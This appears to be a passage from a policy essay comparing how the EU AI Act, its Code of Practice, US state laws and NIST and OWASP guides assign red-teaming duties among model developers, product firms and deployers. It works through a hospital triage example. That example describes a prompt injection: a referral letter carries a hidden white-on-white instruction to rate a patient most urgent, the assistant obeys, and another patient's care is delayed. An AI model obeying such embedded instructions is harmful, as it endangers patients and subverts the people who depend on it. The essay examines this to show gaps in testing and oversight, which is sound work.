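GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, which shows why the second requirement matters. Under the Code, a developer could not properly report only the lower score if its customers would use the better harness. The developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. Unlike a single attack success rate, that comparison separates what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent.

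The developer must also update the report if new tools, or changes in how companies build the model into products, materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. After release, the developer must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, for instance by taking legal action.

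These duties have two limits. First, a developer has to match only the uses it plans itself or knows about from similar models, and it may know little about what thousands of customers build. Second, the chapter covers only systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, including risks to public health and privacy, but a single assistant that leaks one firm's forecast would not normally count as a systemic risk.

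The Code also uses "red-teaming" in both of its historical senses. It lists red teaming among the methods for evaluating a model, and elsewhere asks for frequent red teaming of the company's network and physical access controls. A developer that does the first well could still have its model weights stolen if its access controls are weak.

### State laws and voluntary guides in the United States

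California and New York also place their duties on the model's developer. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

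SB 53 does not require anyone to red team a model. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law mainly holds a developer to its own published framework, so a vague framework obliges the developer to do less. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including a model getting around the company's oversight, and this requirement fits the incidents of July 2026 well.

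New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian approach after amendments she agreed with the legislature. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Neither law requires a company that builds an ordinary product on someone else's model to test that product. (The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on export controls, not on a testing duty.)

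NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is organised around risks rather than companies, and places those risks at the level of the model or system, a particular application, or the wider world beyond any one organisation. It warns that tests before release may not match the conditions of use, and suggests field testing and public feedback alongside red teaming. NIST's ARIA pilot later tried this combination.

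OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four parts. For the email assistant, testers would first try to jailbreak the model. They would then attack the implementation, meaning the system prompt, the retriever and the filters. Third, they would test the infrastructure, where they might find an outdated program like the one in Microsoft's video application. Last, they would study the assistant in use, including whether the employee who approves its drafts still reads them.

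| Text | Status | Target | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law, in application | Model with systemic risk | The model's provider |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | The same model, with its expected tools and safeguards | Companies that sign |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk system | The system's provider |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State law | Frontier model | The model's developer |
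| NIST profile | Voluntary | Model, system, application and wider effects | Whoever adopts it |
| OWASP guide | Voluntary | Model, implementation, infrastructure and use | Whoever adopts it |

The broadest texts are voluntary, partly because a legislature needs a duty it can enforce. A court can more easily establish how much computing power was used to train a model than whether a hospital has studied its nurses' habits closely enough.

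### A hospital buys an assistant

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys an assistant from a twelve-person firm, which built it on a large developer's model. The assistant reads referral letters and patient records and suggests which emergency patients need treatment first. Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency triage, so the system is high-risk. If it is also a medical device that needs an outside check, the firm follows the medical-device procedure, which must then include the Act's requirements.

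Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties divide as follows.

| Party | What it must test or check | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, through adversarial testing for systemic risks | From the firm: which tools and software surround the model |
| Small firm | The finished assistant, for its purpose, foreseeable misuse and resistance to attack | From the developer: known weaknesses, notice of changes, and permission and access to run attacks. From the hospital: where letters come from, what the assistant may open, and how staff work |
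| Hospital | Daily operation, through human oversight and monitoring, and the effects on patients' rights | From the firm: instructions, known limits, and a list of the conditions it tested |

The hospital has no duty to attack the assistant. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a consolidated text of these articles, includes a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies. In that assessment, the hospital would have to consider which patients the assistant might harm and what staff should do if it did. That might lead someone to ask about hostile letters, but the assessment is done on paper and doesn't require the hospital to test the assistant with them.

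The firm depends heavily on the developer for information about the model. Article 53 entitles the firm to documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, but the Act's minimum list for that documentation covers matters such as input formats and training data. Descriptions of adversarial testing go in a separate file for the authorities. The firm might therefore never learn that the developer's red team found the model prone to obeying instructions in long documents.

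The 2026 amendments should help. The firm and the developer must set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply, and the European Union has made a breach punishable by fines. The firm should use the agreement to get explicit permission for red teaming. Without that permission, the developer's monitoring might flag the test attacks as real ones, and the developer might close the firm's account.

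All three parties could still miss one failure. The firm tests the assistant with letters that hospital staff upload by hand. Six months after the purchase, the hospital connects it to an online portal where outside clinics submit referrals. Someone sends a letter containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to rate the patient as most urgent. The assistant follows the instruction, and another patient waits longer as a result.

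The developer had no reason to test this, because one manipulated queue is not a systemic risk. The firm tested for injected instructions only in documents that staff had chosen. The hospital confirmed that nurses could overrule the assistant, but the rating looked plausible and the department was busy, so they didn't. Each party may have done roughly what the law required.

Under the law, the firm arguably should have foreseen the portal, and its instructions could have forbidden connecting untested sources. If connecting the portal counts as a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider of the altered system and must test it. But the hospital's IT staff may see the connection as routine and never ask whether it counts as one.

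The gap is wider when a system's purpose changes. Suppose the hospital had bought a general assistant for summarising letters and then decided to use it for triage. The hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the firm would have to tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. However, the firm has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A cautious firm will put that restriction in every contract, and the hospital would then have to test the firm's system without the firm's help.

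Supervision is also divided between the AI Office, which oversees the developer's model, and a national authority, which oversees the assistant. If the developer had built the triage assistant too, the AI Office would generally supervise both, unless the assistant was a medical device. Anyone investigating the manipulated letter would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the firm's software or the hospital's portal, and might need records from companies under two authorities.

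### Developer or deployer?

The first argument for putting the duty on the model developer is that there are far fewer models than deployments. If ten models supply 2,000 products used at 10,000 sites, testing each model thoroughly takes ten red teams, while testing each site takes 10,000. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the advantage could shrink, because hundreds of models might pass the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to keep the duty focused on the frontier.

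Developers also know more about their models than anyone else and have more control over them. They have the weights, the training records and a version that does not refuse requests, and they can correct a hosted model for all its customers at once. A twelve-person firm cannot fine-tune a closed model to find its worst behaviour unless the developer allows it. The duty to test for risks such as biological weapons or large-scale hacking clearly belongs with the developer, because the danger depends mostly on what the model can do.

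Deployers know the setting better than developers do. Only the hospital knows who can submit letters, which records the assistant's account can open and how nurses work overnight. A developer that tried to anticipate these details for every customer would produce tests too general to be useful. Deployers also choose the assistant's permissions.

Hospitals know the setting, but few employ anyone who can run a red team, and a law requiring every hospital to run one might produce thousands of identical reports from consultants. The EU's compromise puts the main duty to test the system on the firm between the developer and the hospital, which is defensible because only that firm designed the whole assistant. But the firm knows less about the model than the developer and less about the setting than the hospital, so the arrangement works only if both supply the information it lacks.

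Article 60 of the Act lets a provider test a high-risk system in real conditions before the sale, alone or with a prospective deployer, and the 2026 amendments extended this to products such as medical devices. The firm could attack the assistant inside the hospital, using invented patients, the hospital's actual permissions and every route by which a letter can arrive. The contract could require the test to be repeated whenever the developer changes the model or the hospital connects a new source. The Act does not specifically require such a test.
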